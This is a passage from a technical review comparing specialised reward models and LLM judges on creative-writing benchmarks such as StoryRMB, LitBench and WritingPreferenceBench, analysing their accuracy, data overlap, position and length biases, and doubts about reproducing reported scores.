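**Human stories.** The group started with 600 items and assumed that the human story was the best in each. Annotators, who were students of English, were asked only to confirm this or mark the item as unsure. The group dropped the 91 items marked as unsure, leaving 509, none of which an annotator decided in favour of a machine's story.

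This is surprising, because in the study that compared general readers with MFA-trained readers, the general readers tended to prefer AI excerpts to human ones. The annotators may have had different tastes from those readers. But people also tend to agree when asked to confirm an answer, and a blind choice among the four stories might have given different labels.

**Items on which language models agreed.** For the all-machine items, four other models (GLM-4.5, Qwen2.5-Max, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1) scored every story, which gave four rankings. The group measured how similar the rankings were with Kendall's tau:

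tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Four stories form six pairs. If two models put five of those pairs in the same order and one in opposite orders, tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. The group averaged tau over every pairing of the four models. An average of 0.6 means two models put about 80 per cent of the story pairs in the same order.

In 394 items, the average was at least 0.6. The group then averaged the models' scores to rank the stories and showed the ranking to annotators, who checked whether the higher-ranked stories were better. When an annotator couldn't decide, the group kept the models' ranking.

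The remaining 230 items, on which there was disagreement, had an average below 0.6, and annotators read and scored all four stories themselves. These are the only labels in StoryRMB for which people started by comparing the stories without a proposed answer.

### StoryRMB results

The table shows the percentage of items each model got right, overall and on the items where each quality best separates the winning story from the others.

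| Model | Overall | Creativity | Coherence | Fluency | Characterisation | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StoryReward-Qwen (8B) | 75.0 | 78.8 | 77.5 | 74.2 | 71.6 | 69.1 |
| GPT-4o | 66.3 | 63.7 | 63.4 | 73.3 | 66.0 | 67.6 |
| Grok-3 | 62.4 | 57.5 | 62.6 | 69.8 | 62.8 | 60.3 |
| StoryReward-Llama (8B) | 61.4 | 60.8 | 64.5 | 53.8 | 62.3 | 67.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.8 | 51.7 | 57.7 | 64.4 | 57.2 | 52.2 |
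| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 53.5 | 53.1 | 55.8 | 60.4 | 47.0 | 48.5 |
| ArmoRM (8B, general reward model) | 49.7 | 48.8 | 52.4 | 56.4 | 44.2 | 43.4 |
| Skywork-Reward (27B, general reward model) | 32.7 | 29.8 | 36.6 | 40.0 | 22.8 | 34.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 24.3 | 30.5 | 22.3 | 16.9 | 25.1 | 24.9 |

Only one of the two specialised models, StoryReward-Qwen, beat the best judge, GPT-4o. Its score has a standard error of 1.3 points, and its lead of 8.7 points is more than four standard errors. StoryReward-Llama scored 4.9 points below GPT-4o, tied with Grok-3 to within sampling error, and beat Gemini 2.5 Pro by 4.6 points.

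StoryReward-Qwen's lead over GPT-4o was largest on creativity (15 points) and coherence (14 points). It led by 6 points on characterisation, which could be chance with 215 items, and by less than 2 on fluency and relevance.

The specialised Llama model scored 37 points higher than it did before specialisation, and the Qwen model scored 21.5 points higher. Their errors fell by similar proportions, 49 per cent for Llama and 46 per cent for Qwen, so much of the difference between the finished models comes from their different starting scores.

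Llama's starting score was no better than guessing. It may have been unable to tell which stories were better, or unable to follow the judging instructions reliably with four long stories. In the second case, part of the 37-point gain comes from learning to give a usable score rather than learning about fiction.

Guessing would score about 25 per cent, and several other general reward models scored too far below that for chance to explain. They must consistently reward some feature of the rejected stories, and Xia and colleagues suggest that they score machine prose above human prose.

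GPT-4o, Gemini and Grok also had a handicap, because each judged stories that it or a closely related model had written, whereas StoryReward had written none of the test stories. A judge that favours its own prose makes a mistake when it picks its own story over the labelled winner.

### A prompted method that matches StoryReward

A result in an appendix to the same paper weakens the main comparison. Xia's group wanted to grade stories automatically in another experiment, so they took an established method of prompting a language model to score stories and checked it on StoryRMB. It picked the labelled winner in 94 per cent of the all-machine items and 54 per cent of those with a human story. They don't combine the two figures, but weighting them by the number of items gives 76 per cent overall, about the same as StoryReward-Qwen's 75.0.

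Other prompted models supplied many of the labels for the all-machine items, which might help a prompted model do well on them but can't fully explain its result. Even if the method matched all 394 labels that came from models' scores, it would still need to match more than 80 per cent of the 230 that came from annotators to reach 94 per cent overall.

The paper doesn't name the model behind this method, so the improvement over GPT-4o's 66.3 per cent could come from a better model or a better prompt. Either way, a prompted judge can score above 66.3 per cent on StoryRMB. The results support the narrower claim that an 8-billion-parameter model can match a good prompted judge on this benchmark, presumably at much lower cost.

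### Comparing four-way and pairwise scores

On StoryRMB, a model has to pick the best of four stories, while on LitBench it picks the better of two. StoryRMB is harder because the model has to rank the best story above three others. StoryReward-Qwen's 75 per cent on StoryRMB is therefore not necessarily a worse result than the 78 per cent that the trained models reached on LitBench.

If the three comparisons were independent and the model got each one right with probability q, it would get the item right with probability q³. For the model to get 75 per cent of items right, q would have to be the cube root of 0.75, or about 91 per cent.

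The comparisons aren't independent, because all three use the same score for the winning story. If the model underrates that story, it is likely to get several comparisons wrong at once. The cube rule also underestimates the accuracy of guessing, predicting 0.5³, or 12.5 per cent, when a random pick from four stories is right 25 per cent of the time.

The Bradley-Terry formula avoids this problem. If the winner's score is d points above each of the other three, the probability of picking it from all four is

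P(best of four) = e^d / (e^d + 3)

Setting this to 0.75 gives e^d = 9, so the probability of picking the winner over any one rival is 9/(9 + 1), or 90 per cent.

Accuracy on four-way items sets limits on accuracy on pairs, without any assumptions. The model scores the winner above all three rivals when it gets an item right, and above at most two of them when it gets an item wrong. An accuracy of 75 per cent on four-way items therefore means between 75 and 92 per cent on pairs of the winner and one rival.

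| Model | Four-way accuracy (%) | Possible pairwise accuracy (%) | Bradley-Terry estimate (%) | Estimate if independent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StoryReward-Qwen | 75.0 | 75.0–91.7 | 90.0 | 90.9 |
| GPT-4o | 66.3 | 66.3–88.8 | 85.5 | 87.2 |
| StoryReward-Llama | 61.4 | 61.4–87.1 | 82.7 | 85.0 |
| Guessing | 25.0 | 25.0–75.0 | 50.0 | 63.0 |

Converting four-way accuracy to pairwise accuracy also shrinks the gaps between models. StoryReward-Qwen's 8.7-point lead over GPT-4o becomes about 4 points, close to the 5-point lead on LitBench. In the other direction, a model that gets 78 per cent of pairs right would get only 47 to 54 per cent of four-way items.

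These results don't show that StoryReward is a better judge than the LitBench models, because the two benchmarks also differ in story length, in who wrote the stories and in what the labels mean. Any judge can easily rank a pair in which one story is clearly worse, and the converted figures don't distinguish a good model from an easy benchmark.

### The Writing Quality Benchmark

Chakrabarty and colleagues combined five existing datasets into one benchmark. It has 4,729 judgments, but four of the datasets include every pair twice, once in each order, so there are only 3,344 different pairs.

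| Dataset | Different pairs | Texts compared | Basis of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMP test set | 603 | a model's draft, a model's edit of it and an expert's edit of it, two at a time | rankings by three professional writers |
| Synthetic Mirror | 560 | an award-winning author's paragraph and a model's version of the same content | assumption that the author's is better |
| Style Mimic | 150 | an award-winning author's paragraph and an MFA student's imitation | assumption that the author's is better |
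| Art or Artifice | 72 | a *New Yorker* story and three stories by older models, two at a time | rankings by three experts |
| LM Arena | 1,959 | two chatbots' answers to a creative writing request | votes by the public |

Their reward model, WQRM (Writing Quality Reward Model), was trained on the 1,000 LAMP pairs in the training set. It has about 0.4 billion parameters, far fewer than the story reward models. They compared it with LLM judges, Skywork-Reward, and Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text that was not trained to judge quality. Scores are percentages correct, and guessing would score 50.

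| Model | LAMP | Synthetic Mirror | Style Mimic | Art or Artifice | LM Arena | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WQRM | 72.6 | 99.8 | 67.3 | 80.6 | 51.0 | 74.3 |
| Pangram | 56.5 | 100.0 | 47.3 | 72.6 | 48.4 | 65.0 |
| o3 | 41.4 | 67.7 | 67.5 | 85.4 | 59.6 | 64.3 |
| Skywork-Reward (8B) | 54.2 | 90.3 | 34.0 | 68.1 | 55.8 | 60.5 |
| GPT-4o, shown five examples | 40.3 | 39.5 | 67.3 | 68.8 | 55.5 | 54.3 |
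| o1 | 39.8 | 25.8 | 68.7 | 67.4 | 56.7 | 51.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 39.2 | 31.5 | 47.3 | 54.9 | 57.0 | 46.0 |
| GPT-4o | 37.8 | 7.5 | 47.7 | 56.2 | 55.4 | 40.9 |

WQRM's average has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so sampling error does not explain its 10-point lead over o3. But the lead comes entirely from LAMP and Synthetic Mirror, where WQRM is ahead by 31 and 32 points. On the other three datasets, o3 averages 70.8 and WQRM 66.3.

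LAMP and Synthetic Mirror are also the datasets closest to WQRM's training data. The LAMP test paragraphs come from the same project as the training paragraphs and have the same drafting models and the same kind of expert edits. The machine paragraphs in Synthetic Mirror are by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which also wrote two-thirds of the drafts in LAMP. In training, WQRM learned to score those models' drafts below edited versions. Chakrabarty and colleagues count Synthetic Mirror as a test of generalisation because it pairs machine paragraphs with purely human ones.

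Synthetic Mirror is a poor test of writing quality because the right answer in every pair is the human paragraph. Pangram gets every pair right just by detecting machine text. Its average across the benchmark is higher than any LLM judge's, mostly because of this dataset.

Style Mimic gives better evidence that WQRM learned something about quality. People wrote both texts in each pair, so detecting machine prose doesn't help, and Pangram scores at chance. WQRM scores 67.3 per cent, well above chance even with a standard error of 3.8 points. But o3, o1 and GPT-4o with examples do equally well. On Art or Artifice, o3 is 5 points ahead of WQRM, which means little with only 72 pairs from 12 prompts.

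LM Arena is the only one of the five datasets with labels from the general public, and WQRM performs at chance on it. All the LLM judges beat WQRM there, by 4 to 9 points. WQRM was trained on data from professional editors, so this result fits the evidence that experts and general readers want different things from prose. It also means WQRM would be useless for predicting which of two answers ordinary chatbot users prefer.

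The average depends on the weight given to each dataset. The published figure counts all five equally, so Art or Artifice's 72 pairs matter as much as LM Arena's 1,959. If every judgment counted equally, WQRM would score 70.0 and o3 58.2. If every distinct pair counted once, the scores would be 64.4 and 58.6. WQRM stays ahead each time, by about 6 to 12 points.

The judges' averages also hide consistent preferences. GPT-4o, o1 and DeepSeek-R1 average between 41 and 52 per cent, roughly what guessing would produce, because their preferences agreed with the labels on some datasets and ran against them on others. GPT-4o chose the machine paragraph in 92.5 per cent of Synthetic Mirror pairs, and all the LLM judges scored around 40 per cent on LAMP.

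### Shared sources of training and test data

Testing a specialised model on data like its training data is a fair way to find out whether training on a domain helps within it, but it can't show how well the model would judge stories from elsewhere.

LitBench separates its training and test stories by date, so no story appears in both sets. The prompts are less well separated. Fein's group found test stories by searching Reddit for the prompts in *Hierarchical Neural Story Generation* (2018), a dataset of about 303,000 stories from the same forum, and keeping results from 2023 onwards. Many test prompts are therefore probably variations on prompts people had already answered, and some regular authors may have stories in both sets. A reward model could score higher on the test by recognising a popular type of premise or a popular writer's style.

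StoryRMB's human stories come from the test portion of that same 2018 dataset, and StoryReward's training stories come partly from r/WritingPrompts. Xia and colleagues don't say whether they excluded the test portion from training. If they didn't exclude it, StoryReward may have been trained on some of the benchmark's human stories, labelled as winners.

The group also used StoryRMB while deciding how to train the model. They dropped their first recipe, which used human stories as the chosen texts, after the resulting model scored below 30 per cent on the benchmark. Choosing between two recipes this way can raise the final score only slightly through luck, because 1,133 items are enough to tell a bad recipe from a good one. But it favours recipes that suit this benchmark's mixture of stories and labels. A separate development set would have avoided this problem.

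Language models also determined the winner in many of StoryReward's training pairs and proposed it in 35 per cent of StoryRMB's items. One of the four models that scored those items, Qwen2.5-Max, belongs to the same family as StoryReward-Qwen's base model. If models in the same family tend to favour the same writing, StoryReward-Qwen and the untrained Qwen model had an advantage over StoryReward-Llama. Testing each model on the 230 items that annotators labelled themselves could check this.

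### What the judges were missing

LitBench tested its LLM judges without labelled example pairs. On the Writing Quality Benchmark, five such examples raised GPT-4o's average accuracy from 40.9 to 54.3 per cent. Its accuracy rose by 32 points on Synthetic Mirror, 20 on Style Mimic and 13 on Art or Artifice, but by less than 3 on LAMP and not at all on LM Arena. More than five examples brought no further improvement.

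Examples seem to help a judge most when the labels follow an obvious pattern, such as a famous author always winning. Reddit's preferences may be harder to infer from a few pairs. Still, giving the judge examples would make for a fairer comparison with a reward model trained on 43,827 pairs. The reward model leads by only 5 points on LitBench, so even a modest improvement in the judge would matter.

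The judges are also older models that their developers have since replaced. OpenAI released o3 about four months after the full version of o1, and its average on the Writing Quality Benchmark was 12.6 points higher. That gap is larger than any of the specialised models' three leads.

But the improvement varied widely between benchmarks. From o1 to o3, accuracy rose by 42 points on Synthetic Mirror and 18 on Art or Artifice, but by less than 2 on LAMP, and it fell slightly on Style Mimic. A newer judge could therefore overtake a specialised model on one benchmark and make no progress on another. A good score on one of these benchmarks also does not mean that a judge judges prose well in general. On the test set in *Beyond Correctness*, which none of these three groups built, 14 LLM judges averaged 53.9 per cent.

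## Results on benchmarks made by others

A specialised reward model's skill may not carry over to benchmarks made by other groups. WQRM, a reward model trained on professional editors' changes, scored 74 per cent on the Writing Quality Benchmark. But when Xia and colleagues ran it on StoryRMB, it picked the best of four stories 24.0 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing.

### WQRM on whole stories

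WQRM's overall score of 24.0 per cent has a standard error of 1.3 points, so it did no better or worse than guessing overall, but its choices weren't random. On the 265 items where coherence best separates the winner from the rest, it scored 16.6 per cent, about three standard errors below chance. On the 225 items where fluency best separates them, it scored 31.1 per cent, about two standard errors above chance.

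Length is an obvious explanation, since WQRM was trained on paragraphs of 150 to 400 words and StoryRMB's stories average about 3,000. The smaller versions of WQRM combine their internal states across the whole text into one vector and score that, so a clumsy sentence probably affects the score less in a story than in a paragraph. A paragraph also contains little evidence about whether a plot makes sense, which fits the poor result on coherence.

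But WQRM had done well on long texts before. On Art or Artifice, whose stories run from 1,500 to 3,000 words, it got 80.6 per cent of pairs right. That dataset has only 72 pairs, though, and half of them contain a *New Yorker* story and one by an older model. Those pairs are probably easier to judge than most in StoryRMB.

The result could also depend on the version of WQRM. Chakrabarty and colleagues trained ten, three of them small and seven with 70 billion parameters. They trained some only to compare two paragraphs, while StoryRMB requires a separate score for each story. Xia's group does not say in the main text of its paper which version it ran.

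WQRM's training may also have made its choices differ from some of StoryRMB's labels. Language models proposed the winner in 394 of the 1,133 items, and LLM judges disagree with the experts on about 60 per cent of the LAMP test pairs. A model trained to match the experts' preferences should therefore do badly on labels from LLM judges.

This can't explain WQRM's results on the 509 items in which a human story is the winner. WQRM picked the human paragraph in 99.8 per cent of Synthetic Mirror pairs. If it had recognised human stories equally well on StoryRMB, it would have got about 508 of these items right, enough for an overall score of about 45 per cent. It got only about 272 items right in total. It therefore picked the human story in at most 53 per cent of the 509 items, and that assumes it got every all-machine item wrong. If it was guessing on the all-machine items, the figure is about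 23 per cent.

However, award-winning authors wrote the human paragraphs in Synthetic Mirror, while Reddit users wrote the human stories in StoryRMB. A Reddit story may well contain the clichés and needless exposition that LAMP's editors cut. In that case, WQRM would be applying the editors' standards correctly when it disagreed with StoryRMB's label. Either way, its score on paragraphs is not a reason to trust it with whole stories.

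### Fine-tuned judges in 2024

Researchers had already seen this pattern in small models trained to judge chatbot answers. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) tested four of them: JudgeLM, PandaLM, Auto-J and Prometheus. All four had 7 or 13 billion parameters, and three were trained mainly on verdicts from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Their makers had reported that they performed about as well as those larger models.

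Huang's group ran each model on the others' tests and on two benchmarks that none of the four teams had made. MT-Bench contains multi-turn conversations. LLMBar includes four sets of pairs in which one answer follows the instruction and the other doesn't but looks better, for instance by being longer or more fluent. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that matched the labels. The last column gives the range across those four LLMBar sets, where guessing would score 50.

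| Model | JudgeLM's test | PandaLM's test | Auto-J's test | MT-Bench | LLMBar, wrong answer looks better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM (7B) | 82.4 | 68.2 | 45.3 | 48.7 | 23–47 |
| PandaLM (7B) | 66.4 | 69.0 | 40.0 | 55.2 | 17–43 |
| Auto-J (13B) | 77.8 | 72.2 | 53.6 | 51.7 | 21–47 |
| Prometheus (13B; 7B on LLMBar) | 54.2 | 45.3 | 47.8 | 53.2 | 17–33 |
| GPT-4 | 84.2 | 75.8 | 56.9 | 66.9 | 64–77 |

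On their own tests, JudgeLM and Auto-J came within about 3 points of GPT-4, and PandaLM within 7. Prometheus, which scores one answer at a time, beat GPT-4 on its own test. Its scores correlated with the labels at 0.86, compared with 0.74 for GPT-4's.

The gaps were mostly wider on other teams' tests. JudgeLM trailed GPT-4 by 8 and 12 points, and PandaLM trailed it by 17 and 18. Auto-J had the smallest gaps, at 4 and 6 points, and beat PandaLM on PandaLM's own test. Auto-J was trained on human preferences from several existing datasets, which may be why it transferred better.

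Part of the loss came from an unfamiliar format. When Huang's group asked Prometheus to pick between two answers directly, it scored 24.6 per cent on JudgeLM's test. When they had it score each answer separately and compared the scores, it reached the 54.2 in the table. A similar mismatch could also have lowered WQRM's score on StoryRMB.

The LLMBar results are more worrying, because format doesn't explain them. All sixteen scores from the four small models on these sets were below 50 per cent, while the same models scored 53 to 70 per cent on LLMBar's ordinary pairs. They seem to have learned that the more polished answer usually wins, which holds for most training pairs but not for these. This would do less harm in fiction, where polish is part of the quality, but the result shows that a high score on familiar data can come from surface features.

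Huang and colleagues also found that two of the fine-tuned judges, Auto-J and Prometheus, had largely stopped responding to instructions. When asked to judge factual accuracy or toxicity specifically, both did about as well as with their original prompts, and often slightly worse. This is a practical drawback for judging writing, because a developer can tell an LLM judge that the readers are children or that the magazine publishes comedy, but such a note may have no effect on a specialised reward model.

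The group's own remedy was to use the small judge for pairs where its confidence was high and GPT-4 for the rest. This matched GPT-4's accuracy at half the cost.

### WritingPreferenceBench

The tests in that study mostly covered answering questions and following instructions. *Beyond Correctness* introduced WritingPreferenceBench, which has 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs covering fiction, poetry, advertising, speeches, essays and other kinds of writing.

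Two creative writing instructors drafted outlines of the tasks and Gemini 2.5 Pro expanded them into full prompts. Twenty language models each wrote five responses per prompt, and an automatic filter removed about 15 per cent of the responses for serious errors. Trained annotators scored the rest from 0 to 3. In English, the chosen texts average 2.9 and the rejected ones 1.6. Language models wrote every text, so recognising human prose doesn't help a judge.

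The benchmark's makers tested 14 LLM judges and seven reward models. Four of the reward models were scalar, meaning they give each text one number, as a Bradley-Terry model does. The other three were generative and wrote out their reasoning. The scalar models averaged 52.7 per cent over both languages, and the judges averaged 53.9 per cent. The best generative model scored 81.8 per cent in English. The table shows all seven reward models and a selection of the judges.

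| Model | Type | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | generative reward model | 81.8 | 73.3 |
| Doubao 1.5 Pro | LLM judge | 68.7 | 62.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | LLM judge | 65.7 | 62.7 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | scalar reward model | 62.6 | 55.6 |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | generative reward model | 62.5 | 62.6 |
| Claude 4 Opus, with reasoning | LLM judge | 61.0 | 56.0 |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | generative reward model | 56.8 | 50.3 |
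| Skywork-Reward 8B | scalar reward model | 53.1 | 52.0 |
| o3, high effort | LLM judge | 48.1 | 42.0 |
| Skywork-Reward 27B | scalar reward model | 46.8 | 51.2 |
| AceMath-7B | scalar reward model | 46.8 | 53.5 |

None of the seven reward models specialises in writing. The RM-R1 models are general reward models, and Nvidia built AceMath to score solutions to mathematics problems. The benchmark therefore shows how hard this kind of judging is for general models, but not whether a specialised model would do better.

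*Beyond Correctness* describes both averages as statistically indistinguishable from chance, but the averages hide individual models that agree with the annotators much more or less often than chance. With 1,200 pairs, guessing has a standard error of 1.4 points, so RM-Mistral's 62.6 is almost nine standard errors above chance and Doubao's 68.7 is thirteen. In Chinese, o3's 42.0 is about four standard errors below chance.

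Doubao led the other judges, but researchers at ByteDance, which makes Doubao, helped to build the benchmark. A Doubao model also wrote some of the texts, as did Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The printed results appear to contain an error. In English, AceMath and the 27-billion-parameter Skywork model have the same average, the same spread and the same scores in seven of the eight genres. In the eighth, functional documents, one has 48.0 and the other 49.0. Two unrelated models would almost never match this closely, so someone probably copied one row over the other. The error changes little, because the scalar average without AceMath is still only about 53.5.

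Winners are longer than losers on average in both languages, although the makers describe the pairs as length-matched and required each pair to pass a check for large differences in length. The English winners average 1,450 words and the losers 840. The medians are closer, at 962 and 792, so a minority of very long winners accounts for much of the gap. The Chinese winners average 1,874 words and the losers 1,458.

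The paper doesn't report how well a program would do if it always picked the longer text, and the averages allow only a rough estimate. If lengths follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale and the two lengths in a pair are unrelated, the longer text wins about 58 per cent of the English pairs. The program would then beat both the average scalar model and the average judge. LitBench prevents this by balancing its pairs for length.

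**Small genres.** *Beyond Correctness* also reports that accuracy varies widely between genres, and concludes that the models rely on brittle, genre-specific rules. AceMath, for example, scored 18.2 per cent on Chinese poetry and 61.5 per cent on Chinese role-play. But these genres contain few pairs. Judging by the steps between the printed percentages, English has about 25 pairs of poems, 23 of scripts and 29 of role-play, and Chinese has about 11, 11 and 13, so AceMath's score on Chinese poetry means it got two pairs right out of 11.

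When samples are small, a model's measured accuracy can vary widely between genres even if its real accuracy is the same in all of them. With these genre sizes, random guessing would give a standard deviation of about 10 points across the eight Chinese genres and 7 across the English ones. The scalar models' standard deviations average 10.0 in Chinese and 10.6 in English. The variation in Chinese is no larger than chance would produce, but the variation in English is somewhat larger, so there may be real differences between the English genres.

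### Rerunning the top score

*Beyond Correctness* takes its most striking result, the 81.8 per cent, as evidence that judging subjective writing requires written reasoning. The other two generative models' scores don't support this. In English they scored 56.8 and 62.5, no better than RM-Mistral, which writes no reasoning. One of them is the same size as the winner and from the same family, yet scored 25 points lower.

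A second group has since run the winning model on the English pairs as a baseline for its own system, Rubric-ARM. The winning model scored 59.8 (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*).

| Model | English score in *Beyond Correctness* | English score from Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | 81.8 | 59.8 |
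| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | 56.8 | 57.4 |

A gap of 22 points on 1,200 pairs is too large to be sampling error. A general fault in the second group's set-up is also unlikely, since their score for the other RM-R1 model is within a point of the original score.

One possible cause is the order of the texts. Xu and colleagues found that reversing the order of the answers moved this model's accuracy by 12 points on InfoBench, a test of instruction-following. If the original test tended to put the chosen text in the position the model favours, the model's score would be too high. *Beyond Correctness* doesn't describe running the comparisons in both orders. But order alone probably doesn't explain a gap of 22 points, because 12 was the largest shift Xu and colleagues measured for this model, and the shifts on their five other tests were 1 to 8 points.

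In the original row, every other model's score on English scripts also corresponds to a whole number of correct answers out of 23, or in one case 22. The winner's score is 85.9 per cent, which is impossible with so few pairs, because 19 right out of 23 is 82.6 per cent and 20 right is 87.0. It might be a misprint or the average of several runs. The 81.8 is weak evidence until someone reproduces it.

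Without it, large LLM judges have the best English scores. Rubric-ARM, which writes a list of criteria for each prompt and then judges by them, scored 63.2 per cent, the highest in Xu's comparison. But that comparison included only three LLM judges, the best of which was Claude 4 Opus at 61.0 per cent. Doubao 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro both scored higher than Rubric-ARM in the original tests.

Generative reward models don't consistently beat scalar ones on other benchmarks either. On *RMGAP* (2026), which tests how well reward models handle differing preferences, the scalar model from the Skywork family scored 67.7 per cent on writing pairs and the generative verifier scored 62.4 per cent.

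### General reward models on LitBench

*LitBench* didn't test general reward models, so its results couldn't distinguish the effect of learning to judge from the effect of learning about stories. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has since tested six open general reward models on LitBench's 2,480 pairs, with each pair in both orders.

| General reward model | LitBench | LM Arena |
|---|---|---|
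| UltraRM-13B | 69.8 | 59.1 |
| RM-R1-14B | 65.1 | 58.9 |
| UniRRM-14B | 63.1 | 56.8 |
| GRAM-R²-3B | 62.6 | 59.2 |
| GRAM-Qwen3-4B | 62.2 | 55.0 |
| CE-RM-4B | 57.4 | 52.8 |

All six score well below the 78 per cent that the models trained on LitBench reached. The best, UltraRM, is 8 points behind despite having more parameters. General training in judging isn't enough to predict Reddit's votes on stories, so most of the specialised models' advantage on this test must come from training on the story pairs. The two groups' measurements seem comparable, because both tested an untrained Gemma 3 12B and got similar scores, 65.7 and 67.0.

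The RM-R1 result on LitBench adds to the doubts about the 81.8 per cent. The largest RM-R1 model in either study, with 14 billion parameters, scored 65.1, so it would be surprising if a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family judged prose exceptionally well.

Li's group then tried adding story pairs to a general reward model's training data. The mixture had 60,000 pairs, including 6,000 from LitBench's training set. The rest covered general questions, mathematics, code, safety and instruction-following. People had also written critiques explaining their preferences for 12,000 of the pairs. These critiques come from HelpSteer3, a general dataset with many pairs on code, science and engineering, so few of the critiques are likely to be about fiction.

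The critiques address a weakness in how generative reward models usually learn. With only two possible verdicts, a model can reason badly and still be right half the time, and ordinary training then rewards the bad reasoning. EnGRICH trains a second model on the human critiques to list the points that a sound critique of each pair should make. The second model then checks the reward model's critique against the list. If the critique makes m points correctly, misses u and gets e wrong, its quality score is

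F1 = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

Suppose the list has five points, and the critique makes three correctly, misses one and gets one wrong. Its F1 score is 6 / (6 + 1 + 2), or 0.67. The reward model receives nothing for a wrong verdict and 1 plus a bonus proportional to F1 for a right one. If all its attempts at a pair are wrong, it revises one with the help of the second model's notes. After training, the reward model works alone.

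The table compares EnGRICH with two standard ways of training on preferences. DPO (direct preference optimisation) raises the probability of preferred outputs relative to rejected ones. In this comparison, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) rewards only correct verdicts in the right format.

| Training | Qwen3-4B, LitBench | Qwen3-4B, LM Arena | Gemma 3 12B, LitBench | Gemma 3 12B, LM Arena |
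|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.8 | 55.5 | 67.0 | 59.6 |
| DPO | 64.3 | 57.0 | 69.3 | 61.8 |
| GRPO | 63.3 | 56.1 | 66.7 | 61.9 |
| EnGRICH | 65.7 | 61.2 | 69.6 | 65.2 |

On LitBench the gains are small. EnGRICH added about 3 points to each model, whereas Fein's group added 20 to Llama 3.1 8B by training on story pairs alone. The larger EnGRICH model matched UltraRM and judges such as GPT-4.1, and its lead over DPO is well within sampling error. With GRPO, the same 6,000 story pairs made almost no difference.

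It's hard to say why the story pairs helped so little. There were only a seventh as many as in LitBench's full training set, and they made up a tenth of the mixture. Li and colleagues also updated only a small set of added parameters. They didn't train a version without the LitBench pairs, so even the 3-point gain may have come entirely from something else. For Gemma, removing the bonus for good critiques lowered the LitBench score from 69.6 to 67.2, a drop almost as large as the whole gain.

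EnGRICH did better on LM Arena's public votes. Its larger model scored 65.2 per cent, while WQRM scored 51.0 and o3, the best judge that Chakrabarty's group tested on these pairs, scored 59.6. The lead over o3 is more than three standard errors. For predicting what chatbot users will like, a general reward model trained on a broad mixture of pairs currently looks like a better choice than one trained on experts' edits.

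### Newer judges

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested more recent LLM judges in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*. Their benchmark, LongJudgeBench, covers research reports, scientific surveys and other long documents. Its creative writing part is a sample of 263 pairs from WritingPreferenceBench.

Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and its accuracy is the average of the two runs. The group also recorded how often a judge picked the same position both times, which means that it changed its mind about the texts. A judge that does this is right in one order and wrong in the other, so the pair counts as half right. If s is the share of pairs with a stable verdict and a is the accuracy on those pairs, then

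overall accuracy = s × a + (1 − s) / 2

This gives an estimate of a, shown in the last column below. All figures are percentages.

| Judge | Overall accuracy | Verdict changes with order | Estimated accuracy when stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 63.9 | 21.3 | 68 |
| Qwen3-32B, without reasoning | 61.6 | 16.0 | 64 |
| GLM-5.1 | 59.1 | 17.9 | 61 |
| Qwen3-Max | 58.8 | 43.0 | 65 |
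| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 58.4 | 62.0 | 72 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 55.9 | 10.6 | 57 |
| GPT-5.2 | 52.7 | 46.0 | 55 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 51.1 | 78.7 | 55 |

A newer or larger model isn't reliably a better judge here. GPT-5.2 did no better than chance, and Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, had the highest score. With 263 pairs, each score has a standard error of about 3 points. The order of the middle five may therefore be due to chance, but the 11-point gap between Qwen3-32B and GPT-5.2 is probably real.

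The judges also fail in different ways. Kimi-K2.6 is consistent but often disagrees with the annotators. DeepSeek-V4-Flash changes its verdict on most pairs when their order is reversed. On the rest it is right about 72 per cent of the time, though this estimate is based on only about 100 pairs. A developer could run DeepSeek in both orders, keep the stable verdicts and send the other pairs to a different judge.

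Giving the judges written criteria barely helped. GPT-5.2 gained 4.6 points, and every other judge stayed level or lost up to 1.3 points. By contrast, on one of the research-report datasets, criteria raised the judges' average accuracy from 55 to 71 per cent. This fits what Spangher's group found, that written criteria capture less of what people prefer in creative writing than in more technical fields.

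On the creative writing pairs, the judges were no less accurate when the texts were longer, and some were more accurate. That could be because the winners in WritingPreferenceBench tend to be longer. When both texts are short, their lengths can't differ as much, so length is a weaker clue to the winner.

The wording of the prompt may matter as much as the choice of judge. In the original tests, Qwen3-235B scored 46.4 per cent in English and 50.5 in Chinese. A much smaller model from the same family scored more than 10 points higher with Chen and colleagues' prompts. They used only a small part of the benchmark, but sampling alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

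Chen's group tested only LLM judges, so none of these results directly compares specialised reward models with new judges. A search in December 2026 found no scores on LitBench, StoryRMB or the full WritingPreferenceBench for the current flagship models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. The specialised models' leads on LitBench and StoryRMB are therefore over older judges, and the size of any lead over current ones is unknown.

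*Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* gives October 2026 prices for Claude Sonnet 5 as a judge. At those prices, running all 2,480 LitBench pairs in both orders would cost roughly $50 to $135. A flagship model would cost more.

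## Experiments that vary model size and written reasoning

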